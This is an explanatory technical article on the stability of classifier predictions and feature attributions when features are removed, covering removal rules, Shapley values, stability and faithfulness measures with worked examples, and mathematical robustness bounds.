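# Stability of predictions and feature attributions when features are removed from high-stakes classifiers, and how to measure it

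## What removing a feature means, and what can stay stable

A classifier is a model that uses measured inputs, called features, to sort cases into categories. Most classifiers compute a score, usually an estimated probability, and then compare it with a threshold. A hospital might flag every patient whose estimated risk of dying within five years exceeds 20 per cent, and a lender might refuse every applicant whose estimated risk of default exceeds 10 per cent. Users often want an explanation along with the score. A common kind is a feature attribution, which gives each feature a number measuring how much it contributed to one prediction.

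*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) uses two models, one medical and one for credit. The medical model is linear and predicts death within five years from age, income, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference, using data on 25,535 participants in a US national health survey. The credit model is a logistic regression that predicts default on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site. An attribution for the medical model might assign most of a person's estimated risk to age, while one for the credit model might show a refused applicant which features counted most against the loan.

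Either model may lose some of its inputs once it is in use. For example, a laboratory may fail to return a value, a metal implant may hide part of a scan, or a data supplier may withdraw a source. The loss may change the prediction, the explanation, both or neither. How much each one changes depends on what replaces the missing feature.

### Gaps with a pattern

Features usually go missing in groups and in patterns. *Learning from data with structured missingness* (Mitra, McGough and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "structured missingness" for gaps that follow a pattern across many variables. Linking clinical, genomic and imaging records produces such gaps, because many patients have only some of the three. Ordinary clinical judgement can produce them too. In one of the paper's examples, a physician orders a battery of tests according to the patient's age, so those columns are blank for everyone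 outside the chosen age range. An analyst can see that pattern because the records contain age. If the physician goes by suspected disease instead, the gaps depend on something that nobody recorded. Deleting incomplete rows, the default in many software libraries, would remove every patient over 85 in the age example.

In structured removal, the tester imitates such gaps by removing a planned group of features, such as a body region, the columns of one laboratory panel or an entire input type. This is usually a harder test than deleting the same number of values at random, because random deletion tends to leave a neighbouring pixel or a correlated column from which the model can still recover much of what it lost.

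### What takes the place of a removed feature

Most models cannot accept an input with a missing feature. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) point out in *Explaining by Removing* that a trained model is a function of all its features, so removing some requires a different function that accepts any subset of them and ignores the rest. They found 26 explanation methods that rely on such a function and construct it in more than a dozen ways. The removal rule is the way a tester chooses to construct this function.

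Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, write three common rules as one formula. Let $x_S$ be the values that remain and $x_{\bar S}$ the values to remove. The prediction from partial information is

$$f(x_S)=\mathbb{E}_{q(x_{\bar S})}\left[f(x_S,x_{\bar S})\right],$$

which means: draw replacements for the removed values from some distribution $q$, run the model on the completed input, and average the results. The three rules differ only in $q$.

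The simplest rule replaces a removed feature with a fixed baseline value, such as zero, the column's average or a grey pixel. It needs one run of the model and no statistics, but the baseline is arbitrary. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a linear model that uses height, weight and sex, and explains its prediction for a man against a baseline of zeros. Sex receives an attribution of 0 if male is coded as 0, but −10 if male is coded as 1 and the model's coefficients change to match, even though the man is the same and the two models are equivalent. In images, a pixel that already matches the baseline can receive no credit, so a dark area of a scan gets none under a black baseline, even when the darkness is the finding. The choice of baseline also strongly affects how explanation methods rank on deletion tests,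 according to *Back to the Baseline* (2025).

The marginal rule draws replacement values from the data without regard to the person's remaining values. The tester copies the removed columns from many other people's records into this person's record and averages the model's scores. This avoids choosing a single baseline, but it breaks the link between removed and remaining features, and *From Abstract to Actionable* (2025) warns that this can produce implausible data points. For example, a slight patient may receive the body mass index of a very heavy one. The model then scores a person who could not exist and whose combination of values lies outside its training data.

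The conditional rule draws replacements for the removed features from $p(x_{\bar S}\mid x_S)$, their distribution given the remaining values. The completed records look realistic, but the distribution is hard to estimate. Chen, Covert and colleagues give the example of a person 5.879 feet tall. Few others in any dataset have exactly that height, so there are almost no records to average over. Analysts therefore fit another model to approximate either the distribution or the average prediction, and that model's errors affect the result.

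When a value is actually missing, the usual remedy is imputation, which fills the gap before the model runs. Mean imputation inserts the column average, so it matches one of the fixed baselines. Multiple imputation by chained equations (MICE) repeatedly predicts each incomplete column from the others, which brings it closer to the conditional rule. In *Explainability of Machine Learning Models under Missing Data*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) found that the choice of imputation method can change the attributions, and that the method with the lowest prediction error does not necessarily have the lowest attribution error.

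Some models can ignore a removed feature without needing a replacement value. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches, typically 196 of them, each 16 by 16 pixels, and uses attention to compute how much each patch should draw on every other. To remove a patch, the tester sets the attention scores directed at it to a large negative number, which becomes a weight of practically zero when the scores are converted to weights. Convolutional networks, the older design for images, need a complete image, so they can't skip patches this way. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out scattered patches in a photograph of a flatworm, and a convolutional network classified the result as a crossword puzzle. They call this effect missingness bias, a systematic shift in predictions caused by the artificial look of the masked input rather than by the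 lost information. A transformer that skipped the same patches kept its original answer or gave a reasonable one.

Skipping patches can still change a model's predictions. In *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers*, Covert, Kim and Lee (2022) removed random patches from everyday photographs and from radiographs of bones and joints, then measured how much the predicted probabilities changed. Most removal methods caused little change when less than a quarter of the patches were gone. Beyond that, predictions drifted under every method, including attention masking, unless the model had first been fine-tuned on partly masked images. After fine-tuning, plain zeros worked about as well as attention masking. The two studies are compatible, since probabilities can change a lot before the top answer does. Together they suggest that training on incomplete images matters at least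 as much as the technique used to hide the patches.

The last rule is to drop the feature from the data and train a new model. This avoids artificial inputs and lets the new model learn to rely on the remaining features, but the results describe the new model rather than the original. Chen, Covert and colleagues find it unsatisfying to explain the original through separately trained models, because nothing ties their workings to it. A hospital should retrain to find out whether a blood test is worth its cost, but if its analyser has just broken down, it needs to know what the installed model will do without the test result.

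### The Shapley value

Removing one feature at a time can mislead when several carry the same information, since each looks dispensable while the others are present. The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, averages over all the combinations. SHAP, the most widely used family of attribution methods, estimates it. Write $D$ for the set of all $d$ features and $v(S)$ for the model's prediction when only the features in $S$ are present, under whichever removal rule the analyst has chosen. The attribution of feature $i$ is

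$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq D\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

The bracket is the change in the prediction when feature $i$ is added to the group $S$. The fraction in front weights this change by the probability that exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$ when the features are added in random order. The attributions always add up to the difference between the prediction with all features present and the prediction with every feature removed.

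In an example from *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, the model is $f(x)=x_1+2x_2+3x_3$, every feature averages zero, and the person whose prediction is being explained has the value 1 on all three. Removed features are set to a baseline of zero. The feature $x_3$ can be added to the empty group, to $x_1$ alone, to $x_2$ alone, or to both, with weights 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3. The prediction rises from 0 to 3, from 1 to 4, from 2 to 5 and from 3 to 6. Each rise is 3, so the attribution is 3. The same steps give 1 for $x_1$ and 2 for $x_2$, and the three attributions add up to the prediction, 6. For any linear model, the marginal rule gives $\phi_i=\beta_i(x_i-\mu_i)$, which is the coefficient times the difference between the person's value and the average.

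When features are correlated, their attributions depend on the removal rule. Suppose that $x_2$ and $x_3$ are normally distributed with variance 1 and correlation $\rho$. The marginal rule still gives them 2 and 3. Under the conditional rule, knowing that $x_2=1$ raises the expected value of $x_3$ from 0 to $\rho$, so the attribution to $x_2$ includes some of the effect of $x_3$. The attributions become $2+\rho/2$ and $3-\rho/2$, and both approach 2.5 as the correlation nears 1.

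The conditional rule can credit a feature that the model ignores. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) use the model $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1$, with two features that are always equal and take the values 0 and 1 equally often. For a person whose features are both 1, the conditional rule gives each feature an attribution of 1/4, while the marginal rule gives $x_2$ zero. They conclude that the marginal rule is correct, because an explanation should describe what happens when someone changes the model's inputs. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) also rejects the conditional rule, arguing that it assumes causation from correlation. *Explaining by Removing* instead favors the conditional rule, arguing that only this rule agrees with the standard axioms of probability.

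Chen, Janizek and colleagues think the choice between the marginal and conditional rules depends on whether someone wants to understand the model, as a refused loan applicant would, or the data, as a biologist studying genes would. In a test on credit data, they set each applicant's highest-ranked features to the average, one after another. The model's estimate of default risk fell much further when the marginal rule had ranked the features. In gene-expression data from leukaemia patients, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, and the conditional rule recovered more of the 40. The distinction seems sound, though both experiments used linear models, for which the two rules are easiest to compare.

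### Three properties that can come apart

Prediction stability is how little a model's outputs or accuracy change when features are removed. Attribution stability is how little the attributions of the remaining features change. Measures of stability range from counts of reversed decisions to correlations between rankings. Stability differs from faithfulness, which *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) defines as the extent to which an explanation accurately reflects the model's behaviour for a particular input. According to the paper, existing measures of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

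Removing a feature can change the explanation while leaving predictions the same. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal, like one measurement recorded in two units and then rescaled, and the score is $0.5x_1+0.5x_2+0.7x_3$. For a person with all values 1, the score is 1.7. With zero as the baseline, the attributions are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.7, so the leading reason is $x_3$. Retraining without $x_2$ gives the model $x_1+0.7x_3$, which gives every person the same score as before. The attributions for $x_1$ and $x_3$ become 1.0 and 0.7, so the leading reason is $x_1$.

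Each explanation describes its own model correctly. The duplicated measurement contributed 1.0 in both models, but the first divided that amount between two columns. An analyst who had reported the pair as one feature would have seen no change. The attributions can also shift without a removal. Any score of the form $wx_1+(1-w)x_2+0.7x_3$ gives the same predictions on these data, but $x_3$ ranks first only if $w$ lies between 0.3 and 0.7. Real datasets show a milder form of the same effect. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) surveyed 77 public datasets and found that, in 68 per cent of them, retraining with another random seed could change which feature ranked first.

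The claim that predictions do not change holds for retraining but fails under some of the other rules. Suppose the shared value of $x_1$ and $x_2$ is 0 for half the population and 1 for the other half. For the person with all values 1, the score after removing $x_2$ is as follows.

| Removal rule for $x_2$ | Score |
|---|---|
| None ($x_2$ stays) | 1.70 |
| Fixed baseline of 0 | 1.20 |
| Marginal draws, averaged | 1.45 |
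| Imputation with the column mean | 1.45 |
| Conditional draws, or imputation from $x_1$ | 1.70 |
| Retraining without $x_2$ | 1.70 |

With a threshold of 1.5, the person's classification would change under three of these rules and stay the same under the others. A report that a model is stable when a feature is removed therefore means little unless it states which rule was used.

A decision can also flip while the attributions of the remaining features stay the same. Take a fixed model with the score $0.5a+0.3b+0.2c$ and a threshold of 0.9. A person with all values 1 scores 1.0 and passes. Setting $c$ to 0 lowers the score to 0.8, and the decision flips. The attributions of $a$ and $b$, again with zero as the baseline, are 0.5 and 0.3 before and after, because the model is additive and their contributions do not depend on $c$. If the last term were $0.2ac$ instead, $a$ and $c$ would share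 its credit, and removing $c$ would lower the attribution of $a$ from 0.6 to 0.5.

An explanation can be perfectly stable and still be false. A program that attributed a third of the score to each of $a$, $b$ and $c$ for every person would always give the same shares, but it would imply that removing $c$ lowers this person's score by 0.33, when the true drop is 0.2. Measures of faithfulness check for such errors by comparing the change that an attribution implies with the change that occurs. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) treats that comparison and the sensitivity of attributions to small changes in the input as separate measurements, and notes that stability and fidelity are not strictly opposed, so improving one need not worsen the other.

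### When stability is a bad sign

The model that changes least when features are removed is not necessarily the best one. Researchers have found classifiers that still diagnose lung disease from chest radiographs after the lungs have been removed from the images. These classifiers must be using something else, which may be a shortcut, meaning a feature that predicts the label in the dataset without being evidence of the condition, such as a hospital's marker on the film.

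Covert, Kim and Lee set a better standard than constancy for their fine-tuned transformer. After a removal, the model should output the average of its original predictions over all cases that match what is still visible. The prediction should stay the same if a remaining column duplicates the lost one, as $x_1$ duplicates $x_2$, because that average then equals the old score. If the hidden region held the only evidence, the prediction should move towards the population average.

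This standard does not expose every shortcut. If a hospital's marker appears with the disease throughout the dataset, the matching cases share both the marker and the diagnosis, so a confident prediction from the marker alone passes the test. Someone has to know what the marker is to recognize the shortcut. A sharp fall in confidence after a black rectangle covers the organ may mean that the model relied on the organ, or only that the rectangle is unlike anything in its training data.

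## Measures of prediction stability and attribution stability

To test stability, researchers remove features from a set of cases and compare the model's scores and attributions before and after, but they have not agreed on how to measure the difference. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri et al., 2025) reviewed 362 publications that evaluate explanations, sorted their measures into 41 groups and found no standard protocol. A removal test needs only a few of these measures, but each can miss a change that another would detect.

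### Changes in predictions

Write $f(x)$ for the model's score on a case $x$, $M$ for the set of removed features, and $f(x_{-M})$ for the score after removal under the chosen removal rule. Let $\hat y$ be the decision, which is positive when the score exceeds the threshold. Over $n$ cases, the share of flipped decisions and the mean change in score are

$$\text{flip rate}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \mathbf 1\left[\hat y(x^{i})\neq\hat y(x^{i}_{-M})\right],\qquad \text{mean change}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\left|f(x^{i})-f(x^{i}_{-M})\right|.$$

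The flip rate counts the cases where a patient or applicant would be treated differently, but it depends heavily on how many cases lie near the threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, a fall from 0.51 to 0.49 counts as a flip, but a larger fall from 0.99 to 0.51 does not. The mean absolute change includes both. Without the absolute value, rises and falls cancel, leaving only a shift common to the whole group, such as the one missingness bias produces.

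If the true outcomes are available, the tester can also plot the AUROC, the probability that the model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, against the fraction $q$ of features removed. The loss at each point is $\text{AUROC}(0)-\text{AUROC}(q)$. Since the AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, it can miss changes in the model's decisions. Suppose two sick patients score 0.80 and 0.60, two healthy ones score 0.40 and 0.20, and the threshold is 0.5. If a removal lowers every score by 0.15, the AUROC stays at 1.0, but the second sick patient drops to 0.45 and the model no longer flags her. Accuracy also misses changes that cancel out, such as when ten decisions change from right to wrong and ten others change from wrong to right.

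### Changes in attributions

A removed feature no longer has an attribution, so the comparison should cover only the features that remain. If the original ranking is F, A, B, C and the tester removes F, the top three change from F, A, B to A, B, C, even though A, B and C keep their order. The tester should delete F from the original ranking before comparing, so that the measure doesn't count this as a change.

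Let $r$ be the number of remaining features, $\phi_j$ and $\phi'_j$ the attributions of feature $j$ before and after removal, and $T_k$ and $T'_k$ the sets of $k$ remaining features with the largest absolute attributions. Four common measures are

$$J_k=\frac{|T_k\cap T'_k|}{|T_k\cup T'_k|},\qquad \rho=1-\frac{6\sum_j d_j^2}{r(r^2-1)},\qquad \tau=\frac{P-Q}{r(r-1)/2},\qquad \text{sign agreement}=\frac1r\sum_j\mathbf 1\left[\operatorname{sign}\phi_j=\operatorname{sign}\phi'_j\right].$$

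The top-$k$ Jaccard overlap $J_k$ divides the number of features that appear in both top sets by the number that appear in either. In Spearman's correlation $\rho$, $d_j$ is the number of places that feature $j$ moves in the ranking. In Kendall's correlation $\tau$, $P$ counts the pairs of features that keep their order and $Q$ the pairs that swap. The formulas for $\rho$ and $\tau$ assume no ties. Sign agreement is the share of features whose effect on the score keeps the same direction.

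For example, a model with six features and a threshold of 0.5 gives one person a score of 0.81. The score would be 0.20 with every feature at its baseline. Setting feature F to its baseline lowers the person's score to 0.79, so the decision stays the same. The Shapley values change as follows.

| Feature | Before removing F | After removing F |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| B | 0.11 | 0.08 |
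| C | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| D | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| E | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| F | 0.01 | – |

The order of the remaining features changes from A B C D E to A C D B E. The old and new top threes contain four distinct features and share two, A and C, so the top-3 Jaccard overlap is 2/4, or 0.5. B moves two places and C and D move one each, so the squared moves add up to 6 and Spearman's correlation is $1-36/120=0.7$. Of the ten pairs, only B–C and B–D swap, so Kendall's correlation is $(8-2)/10=0.6$. All signs stay the same, so sign agreement is 1. The removal therefore looks harmless by the flip rate, the mean change and sign agreement, but substantial by the top-3 overlap.

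The order of the features changes here because the model behaves differently without F, so an explanation that kept the old order would be wrong. The numbers in the table are exact for a model in which F has no effect alone, adds 0.06 together with B, and subtracts 0.02 together with each of C and D. The Shapley value splits each joint effect equally between the two features, so removing F lowers B's attribution by 0.03 and raises those of C and D by 0.01 each.

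Spearman's and Kendall's correlations treat all positions alike. Swapping A and B at the top gives 0.9 for Spearman's and 0.8 for Kendall's, and so does swapping D and E at the bottom, although a reader who looks only at the leading reason would notice only the first swap. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) also uses rank-biased overlap, which compares the top one, the top two, the top three and so on, and gives more weight to the early comparisons. With the paper's weights, the top swap scores 0.80 and the bottom swap 0.97.

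Different measures can give very different results on long lists. *Explainability of Complex AI Models with Correlation Impact Ratio* (2026) resampled the rows of a synthetic vehicle dataset 100 times and found a Kendall correlation of only 0.22 over all features, although the top eight features stayed the same and kept almost the same order. A clinician who reads only the first few reasons could ignore changes in order further down the list, but an auditor checking whether a particular feature matters at all would need to consider them.

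Jaccard overlap also depends on the choice of $k$. With $k=3$, it can only be 1, 0.5, 0.2 or 0, so a single swap between third and fourth place lowers it from 1 to 0.5. When $k$ is close to the number of remaining features, the two sets must overlap. In the example above, any two top threes from the five features share at least one feature. *MCIR* (2026) leaves out the top-20 overlap for a dataset with exactly 20 features, because every method would score 1.

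Exact overlap can understate agreement when features are correlated. Two rankings may contain different blood-pressure columns and so share no features, even though a doctor would see the same reason in both. *MCIR* therefore also measures overlap after merging correlated features into groups, so a method can have low exact overlap but high group overlap. The tester has to choose how strong a correlation justifies merging features, and varying that threshold from 0.60 to 0.85 changed the scores.

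Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, define a reliability index of $1/(1+\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the average distance between the attributions before and after a small change. One version of the change removes one of two duplicate features and increases the other to compensate. An example is the earlier model $0.5x_1+0.5x_2+0.7x_3$, with $x_1$ and $x_2$ identical. Deleting $x_2$ from the original explanation leaves attributions of 0.5 and 0.7. Removing $x_2$ from the input and doubling $x_1$ keeps the model's score at 1.7 and gives new attributions of 1.0 and 0.7. The distance is 0.5 and the index 0.67, but only because the test discards the attribution of $x_2$ instead of adding it to that of $x_1$. The index also depends on the units of the attributions unless the tester normalizes the distance.

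### Variation without any removal

Feature rankings can vary even when no feature is removed, so the tester needs to know the size of this variation before attributing a changed ranking to a removal. SHAP's estimates vary with the sample of records that supplies the replacement values. In an example from Hwang and colleagues, a model trained on German credit data refuses a loan with high confidence. One run of SHAP lists the credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration as the top three features. A second run on the same model and applicant lists savings, checking account status and credit history.

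Hwang and colleagues explained each prediction five times, drawing 100 background records each time, and compared all ten pairs of runs. With a neural network for tabular data trained on Give Me Some Credit, a dataset of 45,000 borrowers, the leading feature differed in 42.9 per cent of the pairs. Results were steadier on the German credit data, where the usual leading feature came first in about 96 per cent of runs. On Give Me Some Credit, 49 per cent of the comparisons for this network showed more top-three disagreement than a reference value from randomly perturbed rankings, but almost none exceeded the corresponding reference for Euclidean distance between the attribution vectors. Many attributions were so close together that tiny changes were enough to reorder them.

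A removal test should therefore explain each case several times before the removal and several times after it, then compare the two sets of runs. If repeated runs on the intact case have an average top-three Jaccard overlap of 0.6, an overlap of 0.5 after a removal is little evidence that the removal changed the explanation. A more repeatable sampling method does not necessarily solve the problem. Condensing the background data into cluster centres made the runs agree much better, but on Give Me Some Credit, 78 to 90 per cent of the resulting explanations differed from one based on the full training data by more than the top-three reference value.

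### Tests that perturb inputs without removing features

Most research on attribution stability tests small changes to the inputs without removing any features. Its measures are useful, but its results do not show how attributions change when a laboratory panel is removed.

Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, argue that an explanation should be allowed to change when the model's behaviour changes. They therefore divide the change in the attributions by another change, $\delta$:

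$$\text{relative instability}=\max_{x'}\frac{\left\lVert\frac{\phi(x)-\phi(x')}{\phi(x)}\right\rVert}{\max(\delta,\epsilon)}.$$

Here $x'$ is a slightly altered copy of $x$ with the same predicted label, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The division in the numerator is done separately for each feature. For relative input stability, $\delta$ is the proportional change in the input. For relative representation stability, it is the proportional change in the activations of a model layer, which can reveal that the model computed the same label in a different way. For relative output stability, it is the change in the model's output before conversion to a probability. High values mean unstable explanations in all three versions.

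Agarwal and colleagues tested six attribution methods and a random control on German Credit (records of 1,000 bank clients), COMPAS (records of 18,876 criminal defendants) and a dataset of incomes. They made 50 noisy copies of each of 100 test cases. No method was completely stable. SmoothGrad, which averages a model's gradients over many noisy copies of an input, did best on the representation and output versions of the measure, beating the others by 12.7 per cent on average. Part of this advantage may come from the test, which adds the same kind of noise that SmoothGrad averages over.

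The output version is the easiest to apply to removals. In the example with features A to F, the attributions of A to E change by 0, 27, 10, 11 and 0 per cent, which gives a combined change of 0.31. The raw output, measured in log-odds, changes by 0.125, so the ratio is about 2.5. But if the removed feature duplicates another, the output stays the same while the remaining duplicate's attribution can double, and the ratio then depends almost entirely on the arbitrary constant $\epsilon$. Percentages also exaggerate changes in small attributions, so a rise from 0.02 to 0.04 counts as much as one from 0.20 to 0.40.

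Requiring the label to stay the same can exclude most of the data. In *Feature Attribution Stability Suite* (FASS), Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar (2026) altered about 70,000 images by rotating, shifting, brightening or compressing them, or by adding noise. They compared saliency maps from before and after the change only when the predicted class stayed the same. Without this filter, up to 99 per cent of the comparisons would have been between explanations of different predictions.

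This figure comes mainly from models that were poorly suited to the data they were tested on. The networks were trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and their predictions stayed the same for 63.3 per cent of altered ImageNet images on average. The share was only 11.5 per cent on CIFAR-10, whose tiny images the researchers enlarged sevenfold, and 28.9 per cent on COCO, for which they gave each network a new output layer without fine-tuning it. The researchers also report that at most 0.6 per cent of predictions stayed the same after horizontal shifts, and at most 9 per cent after brightening. These maxima are too low to be compatible with the ImageNet average, so they seem to describe only the other two datasets.

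Among the pairs that passed the filter, the measures again disagreed. Grad-CAM, which computes a coarse heat map and enlarges it to the size of the image, had a Spearman correlation of 0.97 on ImageNet but a Jaccard overlap of 0.31 for the 100 highest values. The measures compare maps pixel by pixel, so a map that rotated perfectly with its image would still get a lower score. Hiding a region in place avoids this problem because the remaining pixels do not move.

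Comparing attributions only for cases that keep their predicted class makes sense with many classes, since explanations of "cat" and "dog" concern different scores. In a credit model with one default score, the tester can explain that score on both sides of the threshold, so attributions can still be compared when the decision flips. Discarding the flipped cases would also leave out the people most affected by the removal. It seems better to report the flip rate and give attribution stability separately for cases that kept their decision and cases that did not.

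Rajhans and Khawarev (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, measured both kinds of stability in classifiers that detect phishing links and malicious network traffic. They compared a random forest, which averages many decision trees, with XGBoost, which adds up small corrections from many trees. An attacker could alter each feature by up to 0.3 standard deviations. Their robustness index is the model's average accuracy over all attack strengths up to this maximum. The explainability stability index is

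$$\text{ESI}=1-\frac1{\epsilon_{\max}}\int_0^{\epsilon_{\max}}\frac{\bar D(\epsilon)}{\bar D(\epsilon_{\max})}\,d\epsilon,$$

where $\epsilon$ is now the strength of the attack and $\bar D(\epsilon)$ the mean absolute change in the SHAP values at that strength.

In the main test, XGBoost's attributions were less stable than the random forest's on all four datasets. On the phishing data, its index was 0.11, against 0.29 for the random forest. Its predictions looked very robust, with an index of 0.98, but the attack relied on estimated slopes, and XGBoost's output is flat between the split points of its trees, which may have weakened the attack. Under a stronger attack that searches at random, the two models' predictions were about equally robust on two datasets, and XGBoost's were more robust on a third. On the fourth, the phishing data, XGBoost scored only 0.36 and the random forest 0.79.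 Under the same attack, XGBoost's attributions were less stable than the random forest's on two datasets, about equally stable on one, and more stable on the other.

The formula may explain part of this pattern, because it divides by the model's own largest change and so measures how early the attributions move but not how far. Attributions that drift in a straight line score 0.5 whether the total drift is large or tiny. Rajhans and Khawarev advise against using the index to compare the size of changes between models. Their results support the narrower conclusion that changes too weak to flip a prediction can still alter its SHAP values considerably. For a removal test, the absolute drift would be more informative if both models' attributions are in the same units.

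### Faithfulness measures built on removal

To check faithfulness, testers usually remove the features that an attribution ranks highly and observe the model. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, introduced deletion and insertion curves for images. To draw a deletion curve, the tester removes pixels in order of attributed importance and plots the model's confidence in its original class. If $M_q$ is the most important fraction $q$ of the pixels, the deletion area is

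$$\int_0^1 f(x_{-M_q})\,dq.$$

A small area under the deletion curve means that confidence fell quickly, which counts in favour of the attribution even though it shows that the prediction is unstable when those pixels are removed. An insertion curve starts from an image without its details and restores the pixels in the same order, so a large area is better.

The deletion and insertion curves use different removal rules. For deletion, Petsiuk and colleagues set pixels to a constant value, because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred area from its surroundings. For insertion, they start from a blurred image, because an oval patch restored on a plain background may look like a balloon. A deletion curve that falls slowly does not prove that the ranking is poor because, as *MCIR* points out, correlated features may still be present and supply the same information.

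DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, developed two related measures for text classifiers. Let $E$ be the set of words that an explanation selects, and let $f$ be the probability of the originally predicted class:

$$\text{comprehensiveness}=f(x)-f(x_{-E}),\qquad \text{sufficiency}=f(x)-f(x_E).$$

Comprehensiveness is the drop in probability when the selected words are removed, so higher values are better. Sufficiency is the drop when only those words are kept, so lower values are better. Both measures apply equally well to the top features in tabular data. DeYoung and colleagues present them as a starting point and say that how to measure faithfulness is an open question.

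A developer can raise these scores without improving the explanation. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) shows this with a procedure that changes the model's output when it detects that words are missing from a text. On reports of medical trials, the procedure raised the comprehensiveness of LIME, a standard attribution method, from 0.16 to 0.66 without changing the model's accuracy on complete texts. The score for randomly chosen words rose from 0.05 to 0.65, far above LIME's original score.

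The infidelity measure from *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) uses the sizes of the attributions as well as their order. It is the average squared gap between the predicted and actual changes in score:

$$\text{infidelity}=\mathbb E_I\left[\left(\phi^\top I-\left[f(x)-f(x-I)\right]\right)^2\right].$$

The tester chooses a distribution, draws the vector $I$ from it, and subtracts $I$ from the input. When every feature has the value 1 and removing a feature sets it to 0, $\phi^\top I$ is the sum of the removed features' attributions. Lower infidelity is better.

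### Why faithfulness measures disagree

In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega show how infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness come into conflict, using a model of four features, each present or absent. Its score is 20 when all are present and takes these values when some are absent:

| Features present | Score | Features present | Score |
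|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 4 | 8 | 1, 2 | 1 |
| 1, 3, 4 | 17 | 3, 4 | 6 |
| 1, 2, 4 | 18 | 2, 3 | 7 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 19 | 1, 4 | 5 |

Removing one feature at a time therefore lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. In this example, we compute infidelity for three explanations, P, Q and R, using single removals. For the other two measures, we use each explanation's two highest-ranked features.

| Explanation | Attributions of features 1–4 | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
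|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| Q | 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| R | 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

P has the best infidelity, Q the best sufficiency and R the best comprehensiveness. Any two of the measures rank at least one pair of explanations in opposite orders, even though the model is well behaved in that adding a feature never lowers its score. The measures disagree because they evaluate the model on different inputs. P exactly matches the effect of removing each feature alone, but keeping only its top two features, 1 and 2, gives a score of just 1. Removing either feature 3 or feature 4 has little effect, because each can largely replace the other, but removing both lowers the score from 20 to 1.

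The paper concludes that the measures test different claims, so none of them is simply a bad measure of faithfulness. A reader can treat a list of attributions as a forecast of how removing each feature would change the prediction, or as a set of features that suffice for the prediction. Which claim matters depends on the intended use, and the paper uses the example of credit notices to show how far a particular setting can settle that question.

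In a structured removal test, the tester can choose changes that match how features are expected to go missing. Suppose features 3 and 4 come from the same laboratory panel and always go missing together. P then predicts a drop of 3 when the true drop is 19, a squared error of 256. Q predicts 4, with an error of 225, and R predicts 7, with an error of 144. Under this removal pattern, infidelity ranks R first and P last, the reverse of its ranking for single removals.

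## Mathematical guarantees

A removal test covers only the cases and removals someone has tried, but a theorem can cover every case if its assumptions hold. Lin and colleagues proved limits on how much attributions can change when the input or the model changes. Other researchers have certified that particular predictions stay the same when the set of features the model sees changes.

### Changes to the input

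Lin and colleagues split an attribution method into two steps. First, a removal rule produces a prediction $f(x_S)$ for each of the $2^d$ subsets $S$ of the $d$ features. Then a summary technique, such as the Shapley value, combines these predictions into one number per feature. The first theorem bounds how much each step can magnify a small change in the input, such as the difference between two readings of a patient's blood pressure.

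It assumes that the model is Lipschitz continuous, which means that its score has a maximum steepness $L$:

$$|f(x)-f(x')|\le L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert_2.$$

The double bars denote Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The baseline and marginal rules fill the gaps in $x$ and $x'$ with the same replacement values. The completed inputs are therefore no further apart than the originals, so $f(x_S)$ is no steeper than the model.

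Under the conditional rule, the replacements depend on the remaining values, which brings in two more constants. $B$ is the largest absolute score the model can produce, or 1 if it outputs probabilities. $M$ is the most the distribution of replacements can shift, measured by total variation distance, per unit of change in the remaining features. This distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap. A shift in the distribution can change the average score by at most $2B$ times this distance, so the limit on the steepness of $f(x_S)$ becomes $L+2BM$. If the features are independent, $M$ is zero and all three rules have the same limit.

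In the Shapley formula, the weights of the predictions that include feature $i$ add up to 1, and the weights of those without it add up to −1. If no prediction moves by more than $\varepsilon$, the attribution of feature $i$ cannot move by more than $2\varepsilon$. Over $d$ features, the Euclidean distance between the old and new attributions is therefore at most $\sqrt{d(2\varepsilon)^2}=2\sqrt d\,\varepsilon$. Together, the two steps give

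$$\lVert\phi(f,x)-\phi(f,x')\rVert_2\le g\times h\times\lVert x-x'\rVert_2,$$

where $\phi(f,x)$ is the list of attributions for model $f$ and input $x$. The removal factor $g$ is $L$ for the baseline and marginal rules and $L+2BM$ for the conditional rule. The summary factor $h$ is $2\sqrt d$ for Shapley values.

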